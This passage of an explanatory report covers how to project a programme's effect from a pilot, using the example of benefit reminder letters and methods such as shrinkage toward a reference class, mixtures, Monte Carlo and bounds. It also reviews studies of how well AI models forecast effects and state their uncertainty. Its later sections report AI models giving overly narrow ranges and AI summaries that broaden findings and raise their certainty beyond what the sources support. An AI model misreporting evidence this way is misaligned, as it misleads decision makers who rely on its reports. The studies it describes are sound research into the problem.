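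The proof also assumes a correct reference class, which is guaranteed only in a simulation. Mudd and colleagues studied 167 real experiments that Meta had later repeated on new samples. Ordinary shrinkage predicted the repeat results with an average error 12% smaller than taking the first results at face value. That gain is modest, and the conditions were favourable because a company that runs thousands of similar experiments has an unusually good reference class.

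### Fitting the class to published studies

Shrinkage protects against luck only if luck hasn't inflated the results in the reference class. Suppose an assistant fits the class to journal papers, which are the easiest studies to find. In the same supplement, one standard method gives the journal nudges a mean of about 8 points and a spread of 10.4. Replacing 1.4 and 2 with these numbers raises the pilot's weight to 0.91 and the estimate to 8.0 points, with an 80% interval of 3.9 to 12.1 and a 97% chance of breaking even. The estimate is then back at the pilot's original result, even though the assistant followed every step of the method correctly.

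The large spread distorts the estimate as much as the high mean does. When true effects of 15 or 20 points seem common in the class, a result of 8 looks unremarkable, so the formula barely lowers it.

When no complete record exists, an analyst can fit a model that corrects the published results for selective publication. This is better than using the uncorrected results, but the correction depends on how the true effects are assumed to be distributed. For the journal nudges, the supplement's corrected mean is 5.2 points if the true effects are assumed to follow a single bell curve and 3.2 points if they are assumed to follow a mixture of three.

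### Discounting twice

The opposite mistake is to shrink the estimate and then cut it again. The 1.4-point mean comes from programmes at scale, so it already includes the losses that the second cut is meant to cover. An analyst who has read that effects fall by half at scale might still halve the 3.1 points to be safe. The chance of breaking even would then drop from about 75% to about 30%, and the city would probably abandon the scheme.

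The charity evaluator GiveWell compares charities by estimating how much good each does per dollar. Its *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models* (2023) responds to Noah Haber, who won a prize in its contest for criticism. Haber wanted GiveWell to put a probability distribution on every input and rank programmes by a low point in the resulting range, such as the 20th percentile, to guard against the optimizer's curse. GiveWell replied that it already discounts its inputs for doubt, and that adding a percentile rule would move its estimates away from what its staff believe. For instance, it multiplies the main finding on childhood deworming and adult income by 0.13 because no other study has replicated the finding and the effect looks implausibly large. titotal agrees that anyone who keeps the 0.13 should not add a further correction for the curse, but suspects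 that GiveWell examines each programme in isolation and so still favours those that remain uncertain after the same scrutiny.

GiveWell concedes that it can't show its adjustments are the right size, since it hardly ever observes the true effect. Its objection to the percentile rule is still sound. For the letters, the 20th percentile of the shrunken estimate is 1.7 points, so the rule would reject a scheme that is expected, on the same analysis, to pay for itself by a good margin. A decision maker may have reasons to be that cautious, such as a budget that can't absorb a loss. In that case, the caution should be applied in the decision, where others can see and question it, and the estimate should still reflect only the evidence.

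A further discount is justified when it has a specific cause that the class doesn't already reflect. For example, the estimate should fall if the city will write to people who are less willing than those in the class's trials, or if the extra applications will overload its claims office. If the class consists of programmes at scale, its results already include the usual decline at scale, so that decline doesn't justify a further discount.

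### When people disagree about the class

Reasonable people will put a reminder letter about a benefit in different classes, but the choice often matters less than they expect. The benefits class gives an estimate of 2.8 points and the letters class gives 3.9, and both estimates support sending the letters. An analyst who can't decide can weight the two classes equally, which gives an estimate of 3.3 points. The standard deviation rises only from 1.7 to 1.8, because the gap between the two estimates is small compared with the uncertainty in each.

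A narrower reference class has fewer cases, but they resemble the programme more closely. If it has only three or four trials, its mean is noisy and needs shrinking towards the mean of a wider class.

People also tend to choose the class they know. DellaVigna and Linos asked 237 people, mostly academics, students and practitioners, to predict the average effect of the government nudges. Practitioners in nudge teams gave a median of 1.95 points, close to the true 1.4, while researchers who had never run a field experiment said 5. For the journal nudges, which averaged 8.7 points, the practitioners' median was only 3.3, so their advantage came from familiarity with one setting. An assistant that has learned mainly from published papers could easily make the same mistake as the inexperienced researchers. It is safer to choose the class, and write down the reason, before working out what estimate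 it implies.

### When most effects are near zero and a few are large

The calculation so far assumed a bell curve, which fits the government trials badly. DellaVigna and Linos got a much better fit from a mixture of two bell curves. In their working paper, 78% of trials belong to a group that averages 0.3 points and varies little, and the other 22% to a group that averages 5.1 points and varies a lot.

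With that mixture as the reference class, and the pilot and the town-to-city difference unchanged, the letters have about a 42% chance of belonging to the low group, with an effect near half a point, and a 58% chance of belonging to the high group, with an effect near 7.6 points. The mean rises from 3.1 points to 4.6, but the chance of breaking even falls from about 75% to about 55%. The bell curve put 44% of the probability between 2 and 4 points, while the mixture puts about 5% there, so the true effect is now unlikely to be near the old central estimate.

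These figures probably make the letters look more effective than they are. The high group may consist largely of nudges that work differently, such as prompts that make people choose an option before they can continue, which had an average effect of 7 points in eight government trials. But the example shows why a mean and an interval are not enough when effects fall into two clusters. A funder who backs many unrelated schemes can reasonably go by the mean, since the occasional large success makes up for the failures, but a manager with one city and one budget also needs to know about the 45% chance of a loss.

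In a class that includes some large effects, shrinking every result by the same proportion pulls the real successes down too far. Mudd and colleagues found this at Meta, and their method, which shrinks extreme results less, cut the average error by 21%, compared with 12% for uniform shrinkage. The method helps only where large effects really occur, and inflated published results can make a class appear to have them when it doesn't.

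Some outcomes are all or nothing. The Kenyan teacher reform, for example, worked under one provider and failed under another. If the manager thinks there is a 20% chance that the claims office will be unable to handle the extra applications, so that the letters achieve nothing, the expected effect falls to 2.5 points and the chance of breaking even to about 60%. Presenting this risk separately is better than blending it into the interval, because the manager can do something about it. The analyst also has to check whether the trials in the class already include failures of this kind.

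### When the benefit multiplies several uncertain factors

Decision makers often want to know about outcomes that come after take-up. Suppose the manager asks how many household-years of benefit the letters will produce, and new claimants stay on the benefit for an estimated 3 years on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5 years for the uncertainty in that average. If the two inputs are independent, the expected total is 3,130 (the estimate of extra claimants before rounding to the nearest hundred) × 3, or about 9,400 household-years. The relative uncertainty is 55% for extra claimants and 50% for duration. The relative variance of their product is (1 + 0.55²)(1 + 0.5²) − 1, and its square root gives a relative uncertainty of 79%, or about 7,400 household-years.

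The usual way to combine the uncertainty in several inputs is a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws a value for each input from its distribution, multiplies the values, repeats this thousands of times and reads the percentiles off the results. Carrying over the range for take-up alone makes the result look too certain. Multiplying all the low ends together, and then all the high ends, makes it look too uncertain, because three independent inputs will all fall below their 10th percentiles only once in a thousand times. Inputs that share a cause should be correlated in the draws. If hard-to-reach households are both less likely to respond and quicker to drop out, treating response and dropout as independent will give the wrong mean as well as the wrong range.

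GiveWell's illustration of a mosquito-net programme in Uganda shows that the uncertainty in such a product tends to come mostly from inputs other than the trial result. GiveWell's best guess was that the programme does 18 times as much good as giving people cash, with 25th and 75th percentiles of 7 and 27. The effect of nets on malaria deaths, which comes from trials, ranged only from 45% to 58%. The death rate from malaria among young children ranged from 0.3% to 0.9%, and the adjustment for displacing other funders' money ranged from −58% to −14%. GiveWell sets its percentiles by judgement because a confidence interval from the trials would miss most of this uncertainty, and because most inputs have no standard error.

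*Why GiveWell should use complete uncertainty quantification*, another contest entrant's post, argues for putting a distribution on every input, partly because analysts could then shrink the final figure explicitly. GiveWell prefers to adjust the inputs because it thinks people have better intuitions about plausible effects on income than about plausible benefit-cost ratios. Either approach can work, but an analyst who uses both discounts the estimate twice for the same uncertainty.

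### When the intervention has no precedent

Some programmes are too new to have a close reference class, or any at all. One response is to use a wider class. van Zwet, Schwab and Senn (2020), in *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage*, used an extremely wide one, made up of 23,747 medical trials from the Cochrane database of systematic reviews. Because the trials measured different things, they compared the trials by the ratio of each true effect to its standard error. They estimate that a result which only just reaches statistical significance typically overstates the true effect by a factor of 1.7, and that shrinking results towards this class largely corrects the overstatement.

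The same calculation would reduce the letter pilot's 8 points to 5.6. That estimate is for the pilot town and makes no allowance for the move to a city. Using the government nudge trials instead gives 3.1. A gap is expected because medical trials are a poor guide to reminder letters, but its size shows how much information is lost by using a very broad class. Van Zwet and colleagues anticipate the objection that a new trial is not interchangeable with tens of thousands of others. They offer their method as an addition to other analyses and suggest using it as a limit. For example, if everything else known about a treatment is discouraging, the broad class gives an upper bound on its chance of success.

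Expert judgement is another possible source, though a weak one for individual programmes. DellaVigna and Linos also showed their forecasters details of 14 particular nudges. The median forecasts were correlated with the measured effects, but not strongly enough to rule out chance. titotal raises a more basic difficulty. Nobody observes true effects, so their spread has to be inferred from estimates that contain errors of unknown size. The more speculative the programme, the less evidence there is about that spread, and the more the answer depends on it. At some point a precise weight for the pilot becomes a guess, and the analyst does better to say so and give a range of weights.

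### A distribution, scenarios or bounds

A single probability distribution, such as 3.1 points with an 80% interval of 0.9 to 5.3, is the most useful form when a reasonable reference class exists. Decision makers can use it to find the chance of passing any threshold they care about and to calculate costs and benefits, and anyone can later check it against the outcome. Its weakness is that a single curve doesn't show the assumptions behind it. A Monte Carlo simulation has the same weakness, as GiveWell points out, because it captures uncertainty about the inputs but not about whether the model is right.

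Scenarios suit questions with a few distinct answers, especially when the decision maker controls which one comes true. For example, the manager decides whether the city hires more claims staff, so it makes little sense to assign that a probability. Separate projections with and without the extra staff are more helpful than an average of the two. Scenarios are a poor substitute for probabilities, though. If "low, central and high" projections come without stated chances, the manager has to guess whether the low case has a one-in-three or a one-in-fifty chance, and nobody can ever show that the projections were wrong.

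Bounding is the least demanding method. The analyst states a range of assumptions that informed people could hold and reports the lowest and highest answers they produce, without saying which is more likely. If every answer lies on the same side of the threshold, the decision is settled without agreement on the assumptions. The decision about the letters isn't settled, because the estimates in the table run from 1.6 to 5.0 points and break-even is 2. The analyst can also work backwards from the threshold to find the smallest effect that would justify the decision. The letters pay for themselves if the city gets at least a quarter of the pilot's effect, and a manager who knows the city's claims office may be able to judge whether it will, even when no suitable reference class exists. However, cautious bounds are often too wide to guide a decision, and their width depends on whose assumptions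 the analyst includes.

For the letters, the assistant should present the distribution first, because 126 fully reported trials are a better basis than most projections have. It should give the 25% to 90% range for the chance of breaking even alongside the distribution, because that range comes from a disagreement about the spread that the pilot is too small to resolve. For a new kind of programme with one small pilot, the assistant should present the bounds first and offer any single distribution as one analyst's opinion.

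## How well do AI models judge effects and their own uncertainty?

Several inputs to the letters calculation were judgements, such as the spread of true effects and the difference between the town and the city. An assistant that writes a projection has to supply numbers like these, and for a new kind of programme it may have to guess the programme's effect as well. A decision maker needs to know how far off such guesses usually are and whether the ranges around them are wide enough.

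### How well people forecast effects

Human forecasters are the natural comparison for AI models, and their accuracy is modest. DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025), in *Forecasting Social Science*, analysed 53,298 forecasts from a website where researchers post their projects and other people predict the results. Of the 100 projects, 66 had results available. Forecasters overestimated effects on average, although the average forecast for a project was a good guide to its actual effect. Academics did slightly better than other people, but expertise in the project's field didn't help. More confident forecasters tended to be less accurate, so a manager who follows the most confident adviser would do worse than one who picks an adviser at random. DellaVigna and Vivalt suggest shrinking the forecasts and giving more weight to people with good records.

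Evidence from a pilot doesn't always correct optimistic forecasts. In *Inaccurate forecasting of a randomized controlled trial*, forecasters overestimated a treatment that turned out not to work, and information about a pilot did not change their forecasts. Those who called themselves experts were especially resistant to evidence that the treatment was ineffective.

### Forecasting results from a study's plan

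Vivalt's earlier data showed how badly one study's result predicts another's, and she has since tested whether AI models can do better. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) uses pre-registrations, which are public plans in which researchers record what an experiment will do and measure. Vivalt found 39 papers, nearly all on randomised experiments, whose results first became public in 2026 and whose plans were detailed enough to support a numerical forecast. One AI model wrote questions from the plans alone, and another reviewed them. A typical question was how many percentage points a pricing scheme would add to the probability that a shop visitor buys something. Of the 14,103 questions, 1,459 from 36 papers had a published result that matched the question closely enough and could be expressed in SD.

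Six models from OpenAI and Anthropic then answered without web access or other tools. Each gave a mean forecast and the 10th and 90th percentiles for the result the paper would report, allowing for both sampling error and uncertainty about the effect. Vivalt scored each model only on papers that appeared after its training data ended. For GPT-6 Astra, the newest model, that left 862 questions from 21 papers released since May 2026.

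| Forecast | Median error, SD | Mean error, SD | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.053 | 0.098 | 0.021 |
| Average effect in the other papers | 0.082 | 0.122 | 0.035 |
| Meta-analysis of similar studies (older data) | 0.093 | 0.170 | 0.095 |

Always predicting zero gave a mean squared error of 0.040, and Astra's error was roughly half that. The last row of the table makes the model look too good by comparison, because it comes from Vivalt's older collection of development programmes, which had larger effects and so more room for error. When she rescaled those effects to match the new papers, the mean squared error of the meta-analyses fell to 0.035, and the remaining gap between them and Astra could be due to chance. Four other models still did significantly better than the rescaled meta-analyses on the larger set of papers released since February. The models therefore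 clearly beat simple guesses, but the evidence that they beat a good meta-analysis is weaker.

A median error of 0.053 SD may be small for an economics experiment but too large for the city. Average take-up in the control groups of the government nudge trials was 17.3%. At that rate, one SD of a yes-or-no outcome is about 38 percentage points, so the median error is about 2 points. That is as large as the letters' break-even point and larger than the government nudges' average effect of 1.4 points.

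In the papers where Vivalt could measure the noise in the published results, that noise accounts for about two-fifths of Astra's squared error. After she removed it, the mean squared error was 0.0145, which is a typical (root-mean-square) error of 0.12 SD, or roughly 4.5 percentage points of take-up. By the same measure, an analyst who used the average of the government trials would have a typical error of 2 points, if the earlier assumption about the spread of true effects is right. This comparison puts the model at a disadvantage, because a few badly forecast papers dominate its average error and nudges have smaller effects than many of the treatments in the sample. But until somebody tests models on nudges alone, the average of similar, fully reported trials is a safer starting point for the letters. A model's forecast is more useful when no such trials exist.

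Neither of the two reasoning prompts Vivalt tried consistently improved the models' accuracy. One asked for a structured reference class and the other for a mixture of scenarios. This result doesn't count against reference classes in general, because the models had to rely on memory for past studies, which is a different task from searching for the trials and averaging their results, as some assistants can.

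### What a slope below 1 means

Vivalt also plotted the results against the forecasts and fitted a straight line. If differences between forecasts matched differences between results, the line would have a slope of 1. For the papers since May, the slope was 0.86 for GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Opus 4.8, and 0.90 for Anthropic's Fable 5. With a slope of 0.86, when one forecast is 5 points higher than another, its result is on average only 4.3 points higher. The highest forecasts are therefore somewhat too high and the lowest too low. Moving every forecast 10 to 14% of the way towards the average would correct this.

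The letter pilot's weight of 0.26 in the shrinkage formula is the same kind of slope, so a raw pilot result should be shrunk much more than these forecasts.

The slopes, however, depend heavily on two experiments because every question counts equally. These experiments, one on newspaper subscriptions in Brazil and one on admissions to nursing homes, supplied 594 of the 862 questions, and the plans for both included findings from a pilot. The error figures depend less on them because Vivalt first averaged squared errors within each paper. When she dropped every paper whose plan reported pilot findings, Astra's mean squared error rose only from 0.021 to 0.023.

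### Could the models have seen the results?

A forecast doesn't test a model's ability to predict if the answer was in its training data. Vivalt searched for earlier traces of each study's findings in seminar abstracts, slides and news stories, and excluded the whole paper if she found any. The models could also report that they recalled a result. They did so for some of the excluded papers, which suggests that this check works, and for none of the 39 she kept. Leaked results would probably produce unusually accurate forecasts, so she also tried removing the papers that each model forecast best, up to about half of the total. The models' remaining forecasts were still more accurate than using the average result of the other papers as the forecast.

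Researchers can also revise a plan after they have seen some of their data. Two plans contained statistics from the study itself, such as how much pupils had used a piece of software, and Vivalt deleted these statistics before giving the plans to the models. She accepts that she could have missed subtler revisions.

Selection is a bigger limitation than leakage. Only about a tenth of the original questions were kept, and they came from studies with unusually full plans. The models tended to do better with longer plans. A benefits manager who describes the letters scheme in two sentences gives an assistant far less to work with, so error rates are probably higher for everyday requests. Vivalt also had no human forecasts for the same questions, so her results don't show whether the models would have beaten experts.

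### How much does the model know about the intervention?

A forecast can be accurate without depending much on the intervention. Someone who knows that income rarely changes much in a short study, whatever the programme, can forecast many effects on income well. Koyun (2026) measured this in *Does Your Trial Simulator Know What the Drug Does?*. Three language models read the registered plans of 655 clinical trials and predicted 878 differences between a treated group and a comparison group, then predicted them again with the treatment's name and description removed.

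Claude Sonnet 5, the strongest of the three models, had 57% less squared error than always predicting the average difference when it saw the full plan, and 46% less when the treatment was hidden. Knowing the treatment therefore reduced its squared error by one-fifth, from 54% of that baseline to 43%. For the two smaller models, the reduction was about 8%, close to the smallest the test could detect.

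These figures probably understate what the models know about treatments, because the rest of the plan contains clues from which a model could name the hidden drug class 45% of the time. Sonnet 5 also responded sensibly to the treatment, reversing the sign of its prediction in 86% of cases when the two groups were swapped. However, it may have seen some of the results in training. For one of the smaller models, Koyun could isolate trials that finished after its training cut-off. In those trials, the gain from knowing the treatment was 1%, which was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

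Vivalt's benchmarks don't include a test of this kind. Such a test matters most to a manager choosing between two versions of a letter, because a forecast that would be much the same for any letter can't help with that choice.

### Are the stated ranges wide enough?

For five of Vivalt's six models, between 74.7% and 82.9% of the results fell inside the 80% interval, close enough to 80% for chance to explain the difference, though with so few papers the test could miss a moderate shortfall. GPT-5.1, the oldest model, reached only 65.3%. The models' errors also tended to be larger where their intervals were wider. In this respect they did better than the human forecasters, who tended to make larger errors when they were more confident.

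Other tests have found much worse coverage. In the benchmark by Qin and Andriushchenko, even the best model's 90% intervals were too narrow, and the weakest model's contained only 61.5% of the answers. *LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) tested small, inexpensive models, all now old, on puzzles that ask for an order of magnitude, such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania. The models' 99% intervals contained the answer only about 65% of the time. On Koyun's clinical trials, which are closer to the manager's problem, Claude Sonnet 5's 90% intervals contained only about 70% of the results.

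| Test | What the models estimated | Stated level | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vivalt | Effects in planned economic experiments | 80% | 75–83% (five models), 65% (GPT-5.1) |
| Koyun | Differences between groups in clinical trials | 90% | About 70% (Claude Sonnet 5), 58–63% (smaller models) |
| Qin and Andriushchenko | Quantities in future news | 90% | 62–79% |
| Epstein and colleagues | Orders of magnitude in puzzles | 99% | About 65% |

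Better models explain part of the difference. Newer models generally had better coverage than their predecessors in Qin and Andriushchenko's results, and Vivalt's set includes models released since then. But both studies tested two of the same models, GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.6. GPT-5.1's coverage was about 15 points below the stated level in each study. Opus 4.6's coverage was 16 points below it on the news questions and at most about 5 points below it on the economic experiments. The same model can therefore be badly overconfident on one task and roughly calibrated on another.

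The different interval levels probably explain only part of the difference between Opus 4.6's results. Its 90% intervals contained only 73.6% of outcomes. If errors followed a bell curve, those intervals would be about two-thirds as wide as they should be, and 80% intervals that were too narrow by the same proportion would contain about 62% of outcomes, well below what Opus 4.6 achieved on the experiments. Real errors are extreme more often than a bell curve predicts, and this increases the shortfall in outcomes contained more at high levels. When Qin and Andriushchenko asked three models for 80%, 90% and 95% intervals, the shortfall grew with the level.

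Epstein and colleagues suggest that this pattern comes from a "perception tunnel", in which a model bases each answer on only part of the distribution its knowledge implies and ignores the tails. If so, asking for a higher confidence level barely helps, because the interval can't extend beyond that part. GPT-4o-mini's results fit this explanation. Its 90% intervals contained the true value 63% of the time, its 95% intervals 59% and its 99% intervals 64%. This is a hypothesis about small models, and nobody has shown that the best current ones work this way.

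The task probably accounts for much of the rest. Most effects in economic experiments are small, so a model that centres its range near zero will rarely be far out, and it can estimate the sampling error from the planned number of participants. News questions offer no similar starting point, since the answer might be a death toll or a sum in billions. In Qin and Andriushchenko's test, most models' ranges covered more than 80% of answers between 1 and 10, but less than 65% of those above 100,000. Koyun's results are a reason not to rely too heavily on this explanation, because coverage was poor for clinical trials, which also measure effects. Drug effects vary more than those of most economic programmes, which may explain the poor coverage.

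An assistant can avoid some of these problems by estimating the letters' effect in percentage points and leaving the multiplication by 100,000 households to a calculator, instead of guessing a range for the total. It should also choose a confidence level before it produces a range. GPT-5.4's coverage was 75% when the prompt asked for a 90% interval and 68% when the prompt named no level, and Opus 4.6 showed a similar drop. A manager who asks only for "a range" will probably get one that is too narrow.

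Asking a model the same question again is a poor way to find out how uncertain it should be. When Vivalt repeated identical requests, GPT-6 Astra's forecasts changed by an average of 0.011 SD, about a ninth of its average error. In *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, Chen, Hu and Lu (2025) repeatedly asked older GPT models to pick the correct conclusion from three options for 276 field experiments. Average accuracy was 78%, but the models were right nearly every time on 71% of the conclusions and wrong nearly every time on 18%. Ten matching answers about the letters would therefore be weak evidence that the answer was correct.

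Widening new intervals based on past errors works better. Epstein and colleagues took 500 questions with known answers, measured how far outside each interval the answer fell, and found the margin that would have brought 99% of the answers inside. Adding that margin to both ends of each new interval raised coverage to about 99%. This method, called conformal prediction, guarantees coverage only if the new questions resemble the old ones. To use it for the letters, an assistant would need a stock of past projections with known outcomes, which few organisations keep.

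### Simulated participants

Some researchers use a model to simulate a study's participants instead of asking it for the effect directly. They describe a person, show the model what that person would see with or without the intervention, and record its answer. They repeat this for many imaginary people and estimate the effect as the difference between the two groups' average answers.

Language models can rank interventions well by simulating experiments. *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4, now several generations old, to simulate 70 American survey experiments with 469 effects. GPT-4's predictions correlated strongly with the real effects, even for studies that were not public when its training data ended, and were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts. An earlier version of the paper, *Predicting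 Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues), reported a correlation of 0.85.

Predicted effects can correlate highly with real ones and still be the wrong size. If three letters raise take-up by 1, 3 and 8 percentage points and a simulation predicts 2, 6 and 16, the correlation is perfect but every projection is double what it should be. Ashokkumar and colleagues report that GPT-4 consistently overestimated effects, and Steve Bickley of Queensland University of Technology, in a commentary on the study, puts the overestimate at about a factor of two. He also notes that combining the model's predictions with human forecasts was more accurate than using either alone. Halving the model's predictions would roughly correct the overestimate in the same kind of survey experiment, but nobody knows the right correction for a letter from a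 benefits office.

### Simulations that copy the pilot

An organisation that has run a pilot might train a model on it and then simulate the wider population. *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (Batistoni, Beretta and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach on two trials that encouraged COVID-19 vaccination, one of individuals in Sweden and one of villages in rural Ghana. The researchers tested GPT-4o and four open-weight models (models that anyone can download and train further) from the OLMo 2 and Qwen3 families. They used a fifth of each trial as the pilot, trained the open-weight models on it, and compared the simulated effects with the actual effects among the 60% of participants kept for testing.

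Without the pilot, the simulations were mostly unusable. The untrained open-weight models missed actual vaccination rates by as much as 75 percentage points. Four models trained on other vaccination studies estimated the effect of a cash payment on vaccination in Sweden at 45, 20, 8 and −5 points, while the actual effect among the test participants was 4.7 points.

After training on the pilot, the simulations looked much better, with more than 80% of the simulated vaccination rates within sampling error of the real ones. But in Sweden the simulated effects reproduced the pilot's, including its errors. By chance, the payment had raised vaccination by only 1.6 points in the pilot, and the models trained on it alone gave estimates of 1.6 to 2.8. In Ghana, where each group in the pilot had only ten or eleven villages, the larger payment appeared to reduce vaccination by 6.9 points, but it increased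 vaccination by 11.2 points among the test participants. The models there mostly memorised which pilot villages had high vaccination rates, which was little help in predicting rates in other villages.

Two forecasts that needed no AI did about as well as the models. In Sweden, the typical error was 2.3 to 3.0 points for the models trained on the pilot, 1.7 for the pilot's own estimates, and 2.3 for a forecast of no effect. Sampling noise in the test data was large enough to obscure real differences between these, so the models may have learned something, but a close match with a trial of ordinary size is weak evidence that they did.

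An assistant could easily make the same mistake with the letters. Suppose it trains a model on the pilot data and simulates all 100,000 households, half with a letter and half without. The simulated effect could easily be near 8 points, with a standard error of about 0.25. That standard error reflects only the number of simulated households, which the assistant can increase at will. A manager who saw the simulation next to the pilot would think that a large second study had confirmed the first, when both use data from the same few households.

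### Realistic answers and accurate effects

Researchers often check a simulation by comparing its answers with real people's, because they can do that before anyone has run the experiment. In *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, Li and Ji (2026) tested whether this check shows how accurately a simulation estimates effects. They used three small, old models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku) to simulate 59,508 participants from 62 countries in an experiment with 11 ways of encouraging concern about climate change.

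The simulated answers were about as close to the real ones as the predictions of two ordinary regressions. On a 100-point scale, the models' answers were off by an average of 24 to 26 points and the regressions' predictions by 23 to 24. But the models' estimates of the effects were off by about 9 points, compared with about 4 for the regressions, which had the advantage of being fitted to real participants' answers. Across countries, the realism of the simulated answers had a correlation of only 0.10 with the accuracy of the estimated effects.

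Choosing a method for its realism could make estimates of an intervention's effects less accurate. Li and Ji compared prompts on people who had received no intervention, as a researcher would have to do before a trial. The prompt that gave the most realistic answers made estimates of the effects less accurate in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. In the worst case, the error for climate-related action rose from 8 to 44 points.

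Actions were harder to simulate than opinions. Belief in climate change and willingness to act on it had a correlation of only 0.11 among real participants but 0.39 in one model's simulated answers, so the model overstated how closely willingness to act follows belief. This is a serious problem for projecting the effect of the letters, because many households that approve of a benefit and mean to claim it never send the form.

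How useful a model's predictions about people are also depends on the outcome being predicted. Gao, Han and Liang (2026), in *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?*, measured how much survey data an ordinary statistical method would need to predict as well as a model. The method needed data from about 600 people to match the model on whether someone owns a home, but only about 20 to match it on hourly wages. For an outcome like wages, the manager would learn more from even a very small local survey than from the model.

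Adding real data can reduce the error in simulated effects. In *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (2026), the typical error fell by half, from 0.224 to 0.112, when a quarter of the data came from real people. The real data may account for more of this improvement than the model does. In the Swedish vaccination trial, Batistoni and colleagues used simulated answers to make the estimates from real participants more precise, and the best gain was equivalent to adding 15% more participants. A simple regression on four survey questions about vaccines came within 3 percentage points of the best model's gain for every treatment.

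### Why asking and simulating give different answers

Asking a model for an effect directly has produced better results than having it simulate people. A plausible reason is that a simulation has to get two averages right, take-up with the letter and take-up without it, and the effect is the small difference between them. If each average is wrong by 10 points and the errors don't cancel, they hide a true effect of 3 points. A model that forecasts the effect directly can draw on what it has read about effect sizes in similar trials, which resembles starting from a reference class.

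Simulated people also seem to react too strongly to what they are shown. In three of the four models that Batistoni and colleagues trained on other studies, the wording of the treatment explained 61 to 72% of the variation in predictions, while treatment explained 0.2% of the variation in real outcomes. Most people who receive a letter carry on as they would have anyway, but a model prompted with only a short profile and the letter's text has little else to base its predictions on.

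It isn't clear how much of the difference is due to the method, because none of the studies used both methods with the same model on the same trials. Vivalt asked recent, large models to forecast effects, while Batistoni and colleagues and Li and Ji simulated people with older and mostly smaller models. Better models may well produce better simulations. For now, an assistant that needs an estimate for the letters should forecast the effect directly, and use simulated households at most to spot confusing sentences before the city prints them.

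### Forecasts for programmes that grow

None of these studies tested how well AI models predict what will happen to a programme's effect when the programme moves from a pilot to full scale, which is the judgement an impact projection most depends on. Such a test may exist outside the main studies of AI forecasts of effects. Vivalt came closest, because five of her plans included pilot findings. But her questions were about the next experiment, usually run by the same researchers, and she did not report how well the models adjusted the pilot results.

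A model that forecasts experiments well may not do as well with full-scale programmes. An experiment's registered plan specifies who will deliver the programme, to whom and for how long, while a city's proposal often leaves these details open. Models also learn about effects largely from published studies, which overstate them, and few pilots have published results from years later, when a government office runs the programme. A model's training data may include evidence that effects shrink at scale, but the model could still lower its estimate too little, or make the same adjustment twice.

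The ranges could not be applied directly to the city either. Vivalt's models gave intervals for the result that a paper would report, including the paper's sampling error. An interval copied from such a forecast would be too wide in one respect, because the city's own sampling error is negligible, and too narrow in another, because it leaves out changes in staff, in the people reached and in the load on the claims office. No available data show whether it would be too wide or too narrow overall.

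## Do AI-written reports keep the uncertainty of their sources?

If the manager asks about the letters, most assistants will look for studies and summarise them instead of forecasting the effect themselves. The summary can then leave out the uncertainty in those studies. Suppose that, according to the pilot study, letters raised take-up by 8 points among households in one town, and the assistant reports that reminder letters raise take-up by 8 points. The assistant has kept the number but extended the claim to every town. A report is faithful to its sources if its claims are no broader and no more certain than those sources support.

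### Summaries of single studies

For *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) had ten models write 4,300 summaries of abstracts and 600 of full medical articles. They counted a conclusion as broad if it made an unquantified statement about a whole category ("parental warmth is protective"), described a past result in the present tense, or recommended an action. One abstract reported that the diabetes drug dulaglutide, at either of two doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. One model's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for them.

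The 600 article summaries came from GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek, and experts had already summarised the same 100 articles for a medical digest. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'. If, for example, 30% of the experts' summaries had a broad conclusion, about 68% of the models' would, which is a little over twice the experts' rate.

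Telling the models not to introduce inaccuracies multiplied the odds of a broad conclusion by 1.9 in summaries of abstracts. But the Claude models' summaries were not significantly broader than the abstracts, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved slightly when asked for accuracy.

The measure also counts some harmless changes, such as writing "letters raise take-up" instead of "letters raised take-up". Newer models have replaced all ten models, but the tendency seems to have persisted. A follow-up study, *Generics in science communication*, found that ChatGPT-5 preferred unquantified statements for reporting science, while human respondents clearly disliked them.

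In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) had five models rewrite single sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports, and used GPT-5.4-mini to judge whether each rewrite sounded more or less certain than the original. Depending on the model and the task, between 12.5% and 75% of the rewrites changed the certainty, and most models raised it 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. Larger models did not reliably preserve certainty better than smaller ones. When rewriting findings as news, Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty of 56% and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 75%, but GPT-5.4 did no better than the smallest model in its family.

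The errors can also build up. Haiku raised the certainty of 20% of radiology sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five. An assistant made up of several agents may reword a finding that many times if one agent takes notes, another drafts and a third edits.

General requests to preserve the meaning and invent nothing reduced both increases and decreases in certainty, but increases remained more common. Explicitly telling the model to preserve certainty made the two roughly equal, although about 40% of the rewrites still differed from the source in certainty. Advice about model settings is less settled. Peters and Chin-Yee recommend temperature 0, which makes a model's output as predictable as possible, because it was associated with fewer broad conclusions in their data. However, Belem and colleagues found that this setting distorted certainty more.

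### How SmoothScore works

A research report combines many sources, which may disagree. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) uses "smoothing" for a conclusion that has some support but is broader or more decisive than the cited evidence as a whole. A check that looks for one supporting source per claim will miss this, though such checks find many other problems. *DeepFact* (2026) found that 27% of the claims it tested from AI research reports were unsupported, some because they generalized a local finding too far.

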